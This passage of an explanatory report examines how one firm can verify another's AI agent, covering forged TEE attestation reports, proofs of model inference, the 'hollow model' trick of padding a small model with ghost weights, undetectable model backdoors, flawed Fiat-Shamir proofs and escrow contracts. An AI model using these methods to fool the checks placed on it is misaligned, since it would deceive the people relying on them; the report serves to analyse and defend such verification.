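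Attestation doesn't guarantee that a program's inputs are true either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report from a website. A trusted computer can show that the report came from that site, but not that the report is accurate. The same applies to whatever Birch's mail gateway reports.

The report covers one program on one machine, so it gives no information about other agents Birch runs. Birch can also switch the machine off after Alder's results have gone out but before Birch's have. SEV-SNP doesn't guarantee that a program will keep running, because the host controls the power.

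### How researchers have forged reports

All this assumes that Birch can't obtain the signing key or interfere with protected memory. Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 broke that assumption on most kinds of server TEE (DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory):

| Attack | Machines affected | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Access to the motherboard and a device costing under €50 | Can read and alter protected memory |
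| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 | Intel signing key, and so forged reports |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 | On Intel, signing keys and forged reports; on AMD, keys belonging to protected programs |
| MilanLaunchy with BadFuse (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of the host's software and firmware | The chip's root secret, and so forged reports |

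#### Attacks on the memory

The three attacks from 2025 use an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and its memory. The chips encrypt the data passing through it, but the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted text, so an observer can learn from repetitions. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), summarising their TEE.fail attack in *Poster*, call this a step back from Intel's earlier design for personal computers. The change allowed servers to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. Earlier work estimated that an interposer set-up cost around $170,000, but the TEE.fail team built one for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment.

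KU Leuven, where some of the Battering RAM researchers work, says that Intel and AMD introduced software fixes after the team's previous attack. Those fixes relied on checking the memory at startup, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that the new device can turn malicious later.

The WireTap attack allows Birch's trick of showing one program and running another, despite attestation. Researchers extracted the key that signs attestation reports, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. They told The Hacker News (2025) that any hacker with this key could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code unprotected.

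TEE.fail did the same on newer machines, including some that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. Chuang and colleagues also passed off another computer's Nvidia report as their own. Many language models run on Nvidia processors, so a model could appear to be protected when it was not.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes what these keys could give access to. The WireTap team used a forged report to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that keeps its users' data confidential, and obtain the secret seed that the network's trusted machines share. Chuang and colleagues put Secret's market value at $57 million.

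An attacker pays for the equipment only once, because an extracted key can sign any number of reports. Each additional fake report costs almost nothing and almost always passes, so by the earlier calculation, faking reports is more profitable than honesty.

#### A forgery by software alone

In May 2026, Shen and Qin published a software-only method of forging attestations on Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. Two months earlier, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* had described attestation as a proof that "cannot be forged in software".

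AMD had tried to ensure that anyone who broke old firmware couldn't sign reports as newer firmware. In simplified form, firmware version v, numbered from 0 to 255, receives the secret

K(v) = H applied 255 − v times to s,

where s is a root secret unique to the chip. Someone who learns K(10) can hash it once to get K(9), but can't reverse the hash to get K(11). Anyone who learns s, however, can compute the secret for every version. The chip blocked software from reading s after start-up but failed to block writing to the place that holds it, and Shen and Qin used this gap to recover s. They can forge reports for any firmware version, even one that AMD hasn't released, so Alder gains nothing by insisting on the latest.

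AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack first has to exploit a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. Asad and colleagues also describe the initial route as patched. But Shen and Qin point out that nobody can change the start-up code built into a Milan chip, and that its host can reinstall the old firmware. The host, which attestation is meant to keep in check, can therefore still exploit the flaw. AMD's next two generations have an extra check that stops the first part of the attack, and Shen and Qin claim the full result only for Milan.

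Besides Milan's root secret, another weak point is the start-up firmware, which the host controls. Tom's Hardware describes an attack called Fabricked that can forge AMD's attestation reports through this firmware. AMD's threat model already treats the firmware as untrusted.

### When the other party owns the machine

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for TEE.fail, because SEV-SNP isn't designed to stop physical attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer for attacks like Battering RAM. Intel takes the same position and has indicated that no update can repair the memory encryption in its current chips. The makers do sometimes fix attacks they consider out of scope. For example, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a different attack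 that needs physical access.

The makers designed the hardware for cloud customers, who may distrust the cloud company's software but trust the company not to attach devices to the memory. Asad and colleagues think the recent attacks confirm that the design shouldn't be expected to protect against physical tampering. That is a reasonable defence of the product for someone renting from a reputable company, but it doesn't help Alder if Birch owns the machine, because the design then relies on Birch, the party Alder wants to check, not to tamper with it.

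Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system. He describes it as a three-minute attack, while the Ritual employee says it takes about 15 minutes. Birch already controls the operating system and has no time limit.

Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain networks that admit any machine with a valid report, wherever that machine is located. According to the Ritual employee, every network that responded publicly to the attacks either already had additional controls on who could join or added them afterwards.

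### A host with no stake in the deal

Alder and Birch could both run their programs on a third party's machines. Imamura recommends a host with no reason to cheat either firm, and considers cloud companies natural candidates because they guard their data centres closely. The firms would still have to trust the host not to tamper with the hardware. On Milan machines, they would also have to trust the host's software staff, because the forgery there needs no physical access.

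Guards don't protect against every kind of interference. The Ritual employee points out that in 2023 the US government issued over 11,000 national security letters, which are orders to hand over records without telling the customer. If several hosts run the same program, one honest host is enough to expose a false result, but each host that holds confidential data is another place where that data can leak.

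Birch could also falsely claim to be using a neutral host. An ordinary report shows what a chip has loaded, but not where the chip is. Google publishes the start-up firmware for its protected virtual machines, and the Ritual employee says anyone could run it in a basement and get an Intel report that looked as if it came from Google's data centre.

#### Which data centre holds it

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, add evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component that records what a machine loads. The cloud company certifies the TPM's key. The protocol compares the TPM's records with the processor's report, so Birch can't combine a report from its own machine with TPM evidence from a cloud machine. Rezabek and colleagues prove that the protocol works even if the host's software is malicious, and they built a version for Intel TDX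 on Google Cloud. The method doesn't yet work on AMD's SEV-SNP, which doesn't record enough about software loaded after start-up.

Alder now trusts the cloud company to certify only machines in its own data centres and not to attack them. Rezabek and colleagues argue that the company would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain from an attack. This is plausible for a swap of supplier test results, but less so if Birch belongs to the cloud company. If the link to the TPM fails, Alder can rely only on ordinary attestation.

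An alliance also called Proof of Cloud keeps a register of chips and their locations. It plans to include TPM evidence, but the Ritual employee found only the first level in operation. At that level, human witnesses confirm that a provider has a particular machine, which doesn't scale because someone has to visit every processor in person.

#### Endorsement by a second organisation

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simpler method that needs no TPM. The organisation that looks after a machine signs a certificate for its processor's unique identity number. Alder checks the report as usual, then checks that the number in the report matches the one in the certificate.

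This would work even if Birch had extracted the signing key from its own Intel machine, because Intel's certificate ties that key to the identity number of Birch's chip, which the organisation never endorsed. In tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines, compared with 300 to 550 milliseconds for TPM evidence. The organisation can also revoke its certificate when it sells a machine or discovers an attack, without waiting for the maker.

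Intel's system of ownership endorsements covers only Intel machines, and AMD offers a comparable key only to registered cloud companies. With TEE Anchor, any organisation can endorse machines from either maker. Birch could therefore endorse its own machines, so Alder has to decide whose endorsement to accept. Alder then relies on the endorsing organisation's physical security and on nobody having tampered with the hardware before the organisation received it. Sakurai leaves both outside the design.

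### Showing a property without showing the code

Birch may not want Alder to read its program, which might contain trade secrets. But if Alder knows only the measurement, it can confirm that Birch is running *something* with that measurement and nothing more. Imamura's attestable audit gives Alder more information by running an audit inside a TEE. Alder receives three reports:

1. A building program reports that source code with hash h produced a program with measurement m.
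2. An auditing program reports that source code with hash h received a certain verdict in a specified audit.
3. Birch's machine reports that it is running a program with measurement m.

Together they show that Birch's running program comes from code that received the verdict. Alder never sees the code, but must be able to inspect the programs that build and audit it to work out those programs' measurements. Imamura's prototype covers the audit step by running an existing security scanner on a Python script inside Intel SGX.

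The method can also apply to a language model with secret weights. The audit could report the model's score on a test of how well it resists malicious instructions. A good score wouldn't rule out the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

Birch can run many audits and show Alder only the favourable ones, so Alder should specify in advance which audits it requires. A formal proof can establish a property under stated assumptions, whereas a test with random inputs shows only that nothing failed during that test. Alder has to trust the building and auditing tools as well as the hardware. If Birch ran the audit on its own machine, it could forge the verdict with a stolen key, so Imamura wants a neutral host for this step too. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the hardware in principle, but Imamura considers them impractical for anything as heavy as a full software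 build.

### Trust in the chip's maker

A neutral host, a location proof, an endorsement and an attested audit still depend on the company that made the processor. Asad and colleagues describe SEV-SNP as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in AMD. Alder has to assume that AMD put no backdoor in the chip, keeps its root keys safe and writes firmware without exploitable flaws. Sakurai notes that the maker knows either a chip's signing key or the secret behind it. A maker could misuse this knowledge to sign a false report for any program. The Ritual employee suggests that a government could force a maker to hand over such keys, but calls the idea speculative.

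Some researchers hope to remove the need to trust the chip's maker. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on open chip designs that outsiders can inspect. One of its projects is a signing chip that doesn't store its key but regenerates it each time from tiny physical variations in the silicon. Probing the chip would tend to destroy those variations. That project alone should take four years, and a complete TEE of this kind still needs a feasibility study.

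## Cryptographic commitments and proofs that a computation was done

Cryptography lets Alder check Birch's agent without trusting the company that made its processor. Alder relies instead on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve in practice. A *commitment scheme* lets an agent fix a value now and reveal it later. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Birch could use such a proof to show that its agent's model gave a certain answer while keeping the model secret.

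### A sealed bid without an auctioneer

Suppose Alder and Birch jointly own a testing machine and agree that whichever firm offers more will buy out the other. If Alder's agent names its price first, Birch's can offer a dollar more. They have no auctioneer to hold sealed envelopes, so they use a hash function H:

1. To commit, each agent chooses a bid b and a long random number r, and sends the other c = H(name, b, r), where "name" is its firm's name.
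2. Once both have received a hash, each agent reveals its b and r.
3. To check, each agent hashes what the other revealed and compares the result with the c it received earlier.

The scheme is *binding* if nobody can feasibly find two different bids that open the same commitment. Binding follows from the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash. The scheme is *hiding* if the commitment doesn't help Birch work out the bid. More precisely, if Birch knows that c contains one of two bids, picked by a coin toss, it can't guess the right one noticeably more than half the time.

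Without r, the scheme would be binding but not hiding. If the bids are whole dollar amounts up to $100,000, Birch could hash all of them in under a second and see which result matches Alder's. Because r is random and has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, that search is hopeless. The hash also covers the firm's name because Birch could otherwise submit Alder's hash as its own, wait for Alder to reveal, and repeat the same numbers. Birch would then pass the check without ever having chosen a bid.

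No scheme can have both properties against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If c reveals nothing at all about the bid, every possible bid must have some random number that fits c, so an opponent with enough computing power could find one that fits a different bid.

A commitment scheme binds an agent to a value but not to any later action. Alder learns what Birch bid, but Birch can still refuse to pay. Similarly, if the agents had committed to the word "cooperate" before swapping their test results, opening the commitments would prove which word each had chosen, but Birch could still send an empty file instead of its results.

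### When one side won't reveal

Suppose Birch has committed to $45,000 and Alder then reveals a bid of $30,000. Birch has won, but it can see that $30,001 would have been enough. Birch could claim that its agent crashed and lost the random number, and if it persuades Alder to start again, it might save $14,999. Whichever agent reveals second has this option.

The usual answer is a deposit, which each firm hands over before bidding and gets back only if it reveals its bid in time. Staying silent then pays only if the gain exceeds the deposit, so $15,000 would be enough here. But the firms have to set the amount before they know the bids, so it should cover the most that either could gain by staying silent. An honest firm loses its deposit if its agent really crashes. Giving the forfeited money to the other firm compensates it for the wasted auction, but also gives it a reason to claim that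 the reveal never arrived. So the firms still need someone to hold the money and judge whether a reveal was on time.

### Committing to many values at once

Alder and Birch can also use commitments in their original swap. Birch hashes each of its 25 result files together with a random number. It then hashes those hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash is left, which it sends to Alder. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To open one file later, Birch sends the file, its random number and at most five other hashes. Alder can then recompute the final hash without seeing the other 24 files.

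Before sending anything, Alder can now ask to see three files of its choice. If five of the 25 are empty, Alder finds at least one of them with probability

1 − (20 × 19 × 18)/(25 × 24 × 23),

or just over one half. This works only because Birch has to commit before it learns which files Alder will pick. Most proofs about computations also rely on a commitment followed by an unpredictable question.

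### Proving which model gave an answer

The owner of a language model can commit to its weights too. Gong, Liu and Li, in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe how this works for a company that serves a private model. The company publishes the model's architecture A (the layout of its layers) and a commitment Com(W) to its weights W. A user sends a prompt x, and the company returns an answer y with a proof π. The user then runs

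Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π).

The proof check passes if there are weights that open the commitment and make the architecture produce y from x. If the model chooses its words partly at random, a public, committed seed fixes those choices, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. Birch could use such a proof to show that its committed model produced the answer "send complete results" from the agreed text.

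To build the proof, Birch writes the model's whole calculation as equations modulo a large prime. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a long sum. Many systems check these sums with the *sumcheck protocol*, so the verifier doesn't have to add up the terms (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*).

A sum of four terms is enough to show the idea. Let

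g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3y + 4xy,

and suppose Birch has to state the total of g over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The terms are 1, 4, 3 and 10, so the total is 18. Birch also sends the sum over y alone, with x left open, which is 5 + 8x. Alder checks that this gives 5 at x = 0 and 13 at x = 1, and that these add up to 18. It then draws a random number, say 7, and Birch has to show that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) is 5 + 8 × 7 = 61.

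If Birch had claimed a total of 20, it would have needed a different formula, such as 6 + 8x, to pass the first check. At x = 7 this formula gives 62, so Birch would have to defend another false sum in the next round. In the last round only one value of g is left, and Alder can check it directly. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so Birch avoids detection only if Alder draws the number where the false formula agrees with the true one.

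Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. If the formulas have degree d and Alder draws from a set of size N, the chance that Alder accepts a false sum after n rounds is at most nd/N, which is negligible with 30 rounds, degree 2 and about 2²⁵⁶ numbers to draw from. In a proof about a model, the last value depends on the weights, and Birch supplies it by opening its commitment at the chosen point. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, Birch proves that each input-output pair it used appears in a table fixed in advance.

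Allen and colleagues point out that the cryptocurrency industry often uses "ZK" for proofs that are merely short and quick to check, so not every product with "ZK" in its name hides information.

### What the proofs cost

Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but making one is slow. *zkComposer* (2026) measured how long answering and proving took on a single 192-core machine. The model wrote an answer of 64 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in 94.55 milliseconds, and a system called zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove it, about 1,560 times as long.

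Other systems report a wide range of speeds:

| System | Model | Reported proving speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens | One A100 graphics processor |
| zkPyTorch | Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 150 seconds per token | One processor core |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | About 0.30 seconds per token | Server without graphics processors |
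| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Up to 174 tokens per minute | Server without graphics processors |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens per second | One H100 graphics processor |

The zkPyTorch figure comes from *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), and the others, except Attestable's, come from Xia and colleagues, who warn that differences in hardware, security level and input length make direct comparison impossible. Proving times have still fallen quickly. *ZKTorch* (2025) took 599 seconds to prove GPT-2, while an earlier system took 3,601 seconds on the same hardware. Attestable's figure comes from the company's own blog and belongs in a separate category. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable announced in its August 2026 launch post that it had made zero-knowledge proofs practical, which it said people had considered impossible.

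The equations are responsible for much of the computing resources a proof requires. AI chips are built for quick, low-precision arithmetic, whereas many proofs use numbers about 256 bits long. The prover must also account for every intermediate value in the calculation. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of light fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 TB of graphics memory in total, and fits on one processor only because the system handles the layers one at a time.

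*Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered proofs of inference, and estimated that the overhead for frontier models was orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable. This overhead is less of an obstacle for Alder and Birch than for a company answering millions of requests, because they need a proof of only one decision and can wait a quarter of an hour for it. But if Birch's agent generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning before deciding, a proof covering that reasoning would take more than 17 days at 150 seconds per token.

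Checking only part of the calculation takes much less computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of a model's layers and has run on a model with 70 billion parameters, though only once. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to all the intermediate values and then opens only those along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds for a model on which zkLLM needs 388.3 seconds to produce a proof. Its proof is larger, about 3.4 MB compared with zkLLM's 183 kB. With both sampling methods, as with Alder's request to see three files out of 25, an error outside the sample can go unnoticed.

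### What a valid proof leaves open

The proof shows that some set of weights matches the commitment and produces the answer, but not that those weights belong to a good model or to the one the company advertises. Gong and colleagues demonstrate this with what they call a hollow model. The provider declares a large architecture and fills it with a small model plus "ghost weights" that contribute almost nothing. It can then answer using only the small model's computation and still produce valid proofs for the large one. The cryptography hasn't failed, because the committed weights do produce those answers. The users' mistake was to assume that a proof for a large architecture showed that a large model had done the work.

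Gong and colleagues limit the result to private weights. If the weights are public, or an independent party has published a commitment to the right weights, Alder can check that Birch's commitment matches. But even the right weights could contain an undetectable backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe, and a proof would then correctly show that the backdoored model had approved a betrayal.

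Goldwasser and colleagues suggested requiring proof that the training followed the agreed method. Xia and colleagues' review describes a system that proves low-rank fine-tuning, which adjusts a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, the system takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step. At that rate, proving a thousand steps would take roughly one and a half to three days. Another kind of proof certifies that the finished model reaches a stated score on inputs chosen by an auditor, without proving the individual training steps.

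The other gap is that the proof doesn't cover what Birch does after its model answers. Birch can prove that the model answered "send complete results" and then let its server send an empty file, because the equations don't include the file. As with attestation, the proof doesn't show that the inputs are true, so Alder also has to check the prompt x and the facts in it.

### How false proofs have passed

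*Soundness* means that nobody can prove a false statement, except with negligible probability. Allen and colleagues add that this holds "under standard cryptographic assumptions". Researchers have found failures in those assumptions, in the software and in the equations.

Sumcheck, as described above, needs Alder to draw a random number in every round. Most systems avoid this exchange with the *Fiat-Shamir method*, in which Birch hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result in place of Alder's number. In the spot check, for example, the hash of Birch's commitment would pick the three files. Birch could keep committing again with a different random number until it got a favorable pick. If each attempt had about a one-half chance of success, this would take only two attempts on average. So the method is safe only if each attempt has a tiny chance of success, as in a full proof,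 or if the choice comes from a public source of randomness that Birch can't predict.

The usual security argument also treats the hash as a perfectly random function. In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that this argument can fail for a standard proof system that chains sumchecks layer by layer. Whatever hash function the system uses, they could construct a program for which it accepts a false proof. Given any program and any desired output, they could also write a second program that always behaves like the first but for which the system accepts a false proof of that output. Earlier counterexamples had used proof systems designed to fail.

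The attack needs a specially built program that can compute the hash, so that the supposedly random questions are no longer independent of what they test. The proposed repairs prevent this by limiting how many layers of calculation the program can have or by using a hash that needs more layers than the program has. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the situations highly contrived and doesn't expect practical attacks, but considers the result important for theory because it rules out a general proof of security. Xia and colleagues place most provers for large models in the same broad family. The sensible precaution is for Alder to choose the program and refuse any "equivalent" version that Birch has written.

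Ordinary programming errors have done more damage to working systems. In 2022, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed critical flaws, which it named Frozen Heart, in several implementations of zero-knowledge proofs. The software applied the Fiat-Shamir method insecurely. In the typical error, the hash leaves out the statement being proved, so a cheat can alter the statement without changing the questions. Including the full statement in the hash fixes this error.

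Correct proof software can still accept a false proof if the equations it checks are wrong. In 2019, the developers of Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency payments come from, found that its equations did not require one calculated hash to match the value used in the rest of the proof. Anyone who noticed could have withdrawn other people's money with a false proof. The developers used the flaw to withdraw all the deposits and moved them to a corrected version.

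Some proof systems also need a set-up, in which somebody creates public parameters from secret random numbers and then destroys the secrets. The company behind the cryptocurrency Zcash disclosed in 2019 that its original set-up had mistakenly published values that would have let a forger create unlimited counterfeit coins. A company cryptographer had found the error in March 2018, and an upgrade removed it that October. The company saw no sign that anyone had exploited it. Research prototypes often skip a careful set-up, and the proofs in *Seal, Then Sample* use test parameters generated on the researchers' own machine. Such parameters are fine for measuring speed, but Alder shouldn't accept a proof from Birch if Birch created the parameters.

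### The December 2026 findings

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and correct software doesn't remove them. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They haven't named the affected algorithms, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

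Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed two days earlier that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre's chief technology officer said the affected algorithms were in current use, but declined to name them or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. He expected any exploitation to remain "the domain of national security". That Monday, Anthropic had published a separate, theoretical attack on the newer, quantum-era standards. Independent cryptographers consider that attack impractical, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*.

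The joint statement doesn't mention digital signatures, so it leaves open whether any signature method is among those weakened. An earlier attack on HAWK, a proposed signature method that no production system was using, shows what such a weakness could mean. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported the attack in July. It takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can confirm this attack by running the code and watching it recover keys and sign chosen messages.

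If Birch could recover signing keys for a signature method in use, Alder's checks would pass as usual, because a signature forged with a recovered key is as valid as a real one. Birch could sign an attestation report on behalf of a chip it had never had access to. It could also forge the cloud company's certificate, or the second organisation's endorsement, that should have exposed the false report. It could accept agreements in Alder's name and authorise payments from accounts that Alder controls by signature. It could also disown its own signed promises by claiming that somebody had forged them.

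Some commitments and proofs are secure only while a mathematical problem about elliptic curves remains hard to solve. If it became easy, Birch could open one commitment to two different values and so prove false statements about its model. Other proofs use only hashes and error-correcting codes, and Xia and colleagues consider these plausibly safe even against quantum computers. Signature schemes also have post-quantum replacements, but Birch switching to one protects Alder only if Alder also stops accepting signatures made with the old scheme.

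## Escrow by smart contract, and the identities and reputations behind it

A proof can show what Birch's model answered, but it can't make Birch send its results or pay a penalty for breaking a promise. A smart contract can at least hold the money. It is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Those computers all run the same program, so neither firm has to trust the other's server. Once Alder pays into the contract, the program's rules determine who receives the money. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma*, point out that such a contract can't constrain what the parties do outside it and can only make cheating there unprofitable.

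### A job worth 100 tokens

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for escrow used by AI agents on Ethereum, a leading blockchain for smart contracts. Each job has a client who pays, a provider who does the work, and an evaluator who decides whether the provider has earned the money.

Suppose Alder hires Birch to test one more supplier's parts by Friday for 100 tokens, which are units of a digital currency. An independent laboratory will judge the work, and the platform that runs the contract charges 2%.

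1. While the job is *open*, the firms agree on the price. The contract holds no money yet, and Alder can cancel.
2. Alder pays in 100 tokens, and the job is *funded*. Alder can no longer withdraw the money on its own.
3. Birch does the work and records a hash of its report in the contract. The job is now *submitted*.

It can then end in three ways:

| Final state | Who brings it about | Birch gets | Platform gets | Alder gets back |
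|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | The laboratory approves the work | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| Rejected | The laboratory rejects the work | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Expired | Anyone, once the deadline has passed | 0 | 0 | 100 |

This restricts where Alder's money can go, but not how anyone behaves. The laboratory can't redirect the payment to a stranger, but it can approve an empty report or reject a perfect one, and neither firm can appeal. The standard also lets the client be the evaluator. If Alder takes that role, it can read Birch's report, reject it and get all its money back. In that case, Birch can tell from the escrow only that Alder has 100 tokens.

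The laboratory may also fail to respond by Friday. Anyone can then trigger the refund, and Birch goes unpaid. Alder may already have the report, because only its hash went through the contract.

The example code published with the standard calculates the platform's fee when the evaluator approves the work. An administrator can change the fee before then, so Birch can't be sure of receiving 98 tokens. The code can also pay the evaluator a fee, but only for an approval, which gives the laboratory a reason to approve. The client may attach an extra program, called a hook, that runs before and after most steps. A faulty or malicious hook can block approval until the deadline, after which Alder gets its refund, so Birch should read the hook before starting work.

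A program can sometimes replace the laboratory, because the evaluator can itself be a smart contract, such as one that checks a zero-knowledge proof. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026) tested this with jobs in which the provider had to hash a document. The evaluator contract recomputed the hash and compared the two before accepting or rejecting the work. No contract can check in this way whether Birch really tested the parts. In one version, the provider could start the hash check itself, so it didn't depend on anyone else responding in time. The tests also covered late decisions. The basic escrow still accepts an approval after the deadline if nobody has claimed the refund, so the outcome depends on whether the approval or the refund claim comes first.

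### The designers' reasons and the objections

Crapis and colleagues wanted a standard small enough for developers to combine with other standards. They give the decision to the evaluator alone so that a client can't take its money back once the provider has started work. After the deadline, the client can recover the money without waiting for a formal rejection, and hooks can't block that refund. The client can also be the evaluator, for jobs where no third party is available. For valuable jobs, Crapis and colleagues advise relying on the evaluator's reputation or on a deposit it could lose.

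In the *ERC-8183* discussion on Ethereum Magicians, a developers' forum, one participant proposed making payment the default and using the blockchain only for disputes, which should be rare. A developer of Alkahest, an existing escrow system, objected that ERC-8183, unlike Alkahest, doesn't let a rejected provider fix a small mistake and resubmit the work. The developer also worried that the standards process was making a particular organisation's design look neutral. Others saw nothing in the standard specific to AI agents, and one of them said credit card companies already provide escrow for every transaction.

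The objections to the evaluator matter more for commitment. A participant who had run a similar system since December 2025 reported that judging research or creative work reliably took a lot of trial and error. ThoughtProof's developers, who make a verification tool, called that system's single AI judge a single point of failure and proposed requiring agreement among at least three models. In their test, three models from different companies agreed on 49 of 50 clear prompts but disagreed on 10 of 50 borderline ones. The developers admitted that the sample was small and that two of the models were almost equally strict, so the third opinion added little.

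Several judges don't help if Birch controls them. A later poster in the thread pointed out that the provider and the evaluator may be the same party using two addresses, the account numbers that identify users to the contract. Birch could then approve its own work and collect the payment while Alder got nothing, and the record would show an ordinary completed job. A respondent conceded that a contract can check that two addresses differ, but not that different parties control them, and suggested drawing the evaluator at random from a pool of participants who have each put down a deposit.

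A random draw makes it harder for Birch to choose its own judge, but Birch could still bribe evaluators or fill the pool with its own identities. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists both as threats. If Birch owns 30 of the 100 evaluators in the pool, it will judge its own work 30% of the time, so the deposits have to make 30 identities expensive to maintain.

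### Two deposits instead of an evaluator

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari do without an evaluator by taking a deposit from both sides. They mention an ancient precedent in Julius Caesar's account of the Belgic tribes, who gave one another hostages when they formed an alliance. Suppose Birch sells Alder a file for 100 tokens, the file is worth 130 to Alder, and each firm deposits 50:

1. Birch publishes a contract containing the price and the file's hash, and pays in its deposit.
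2. Alder pays in the price and its own deposit.
3. Birch sends Alder the file, encrypted and signed.
4. Alder either accepts the file or complains, sending the contract Birch's signed message as evidence.
5. If Alder accepts, the contract pays Birch and returns both deposits. If Alder complains, the contract hashes the file it was sent, compares the result with the published hash, and takes the deposit of whichever firm was in the wrong.

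Assuming that supplying the file costs Birch nothing, the payoffs are:

| Birch sends | Alder's response | Alder's payoff | Birch's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right file | Accepts | 30 | 100 |
| The right file | Complains falsely | −20 | 100 |
| The right file | Doesn't respond | −20 | −50 |
| A wrong file, properly signed | Complains | 0 | −50 |
| Unreadable data | Complains | −150 | −50 |

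If Alder receives the right file, its best response is to accept, because any other response loses its deposit. Birch can foresee this, so it does best by sending the right file. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari prove that, for any deposits above zero, honest trade is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the only pair of plans in which neither side could do better by changing course at any stage.

The proof is weaker than it looks because it leaves out the option of accepting unreadable data. Accepting would cost Alder only the price of 100, while complaining would cost it 150. The analysis also leaves out players willing to take a loss to harm the other side.

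When both sides pay a deposit, a buyer who stays silent gains nothing, whereas in ERC-8183 silence leads to a refund. But silence also locks up both sides' money permanently. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) describes a simpler version, without a hash, in which each side deposits twice the price and the money stays locked until the buyer confirms delivery. At a price of 100, each firm deposits 200. Once Alder confirms, it can withdraw 100 and Birch can withdraw 300. If Alder receives the goods and never confirms, it loses that 100 and Birch loses the 300.

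*Extracting Smart Contracts Tested and Verified in Coq* (2020) gives a machine-checked proof that a completed and confirmed sale moves exactly the price from buyer to seller. The proof assumes that both sides follow the protocol to the end. It covers the contract as written in Coq, a language for checking proofs, not the translated version that would run on a blockchain.

In Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's version, Alder must know the file's correct hash before seeing the file. An outside laboratory that had already examined the file could supply the hash, but a test report that Birch hasn't written yet has no hash to compare. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari think an exchange that the buyer can't verify would be much harder, and perhaps impossible, without a trusted third party.

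### Contracts that do something other than they seem to

All of this assumes that Alder knows what the contract does. The contract's code is on a public blockchain, but Alder could misread it, the code could change after Alder reads it, or the text Alder reads could belong to a different program.

#### Code that seems to offer a payout

*The Art of The Scam* (Torres, Steichen and State, 2019) studies *honeypots*, contracts that appear to contain a mistake that lets anyone take the money they hold. To exploit the mistake, the victim must first pay something in, and a less visible feature of the contract then traps the payment. One kind seems to offer its whole balance to anyone who pays in at least that much. Ethereum adds the payment to the balance before the program runs, so the program compares the payment with the new balance, not the old one as the victim assumes. The payment is therefore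 always too small unless the contract was empty.

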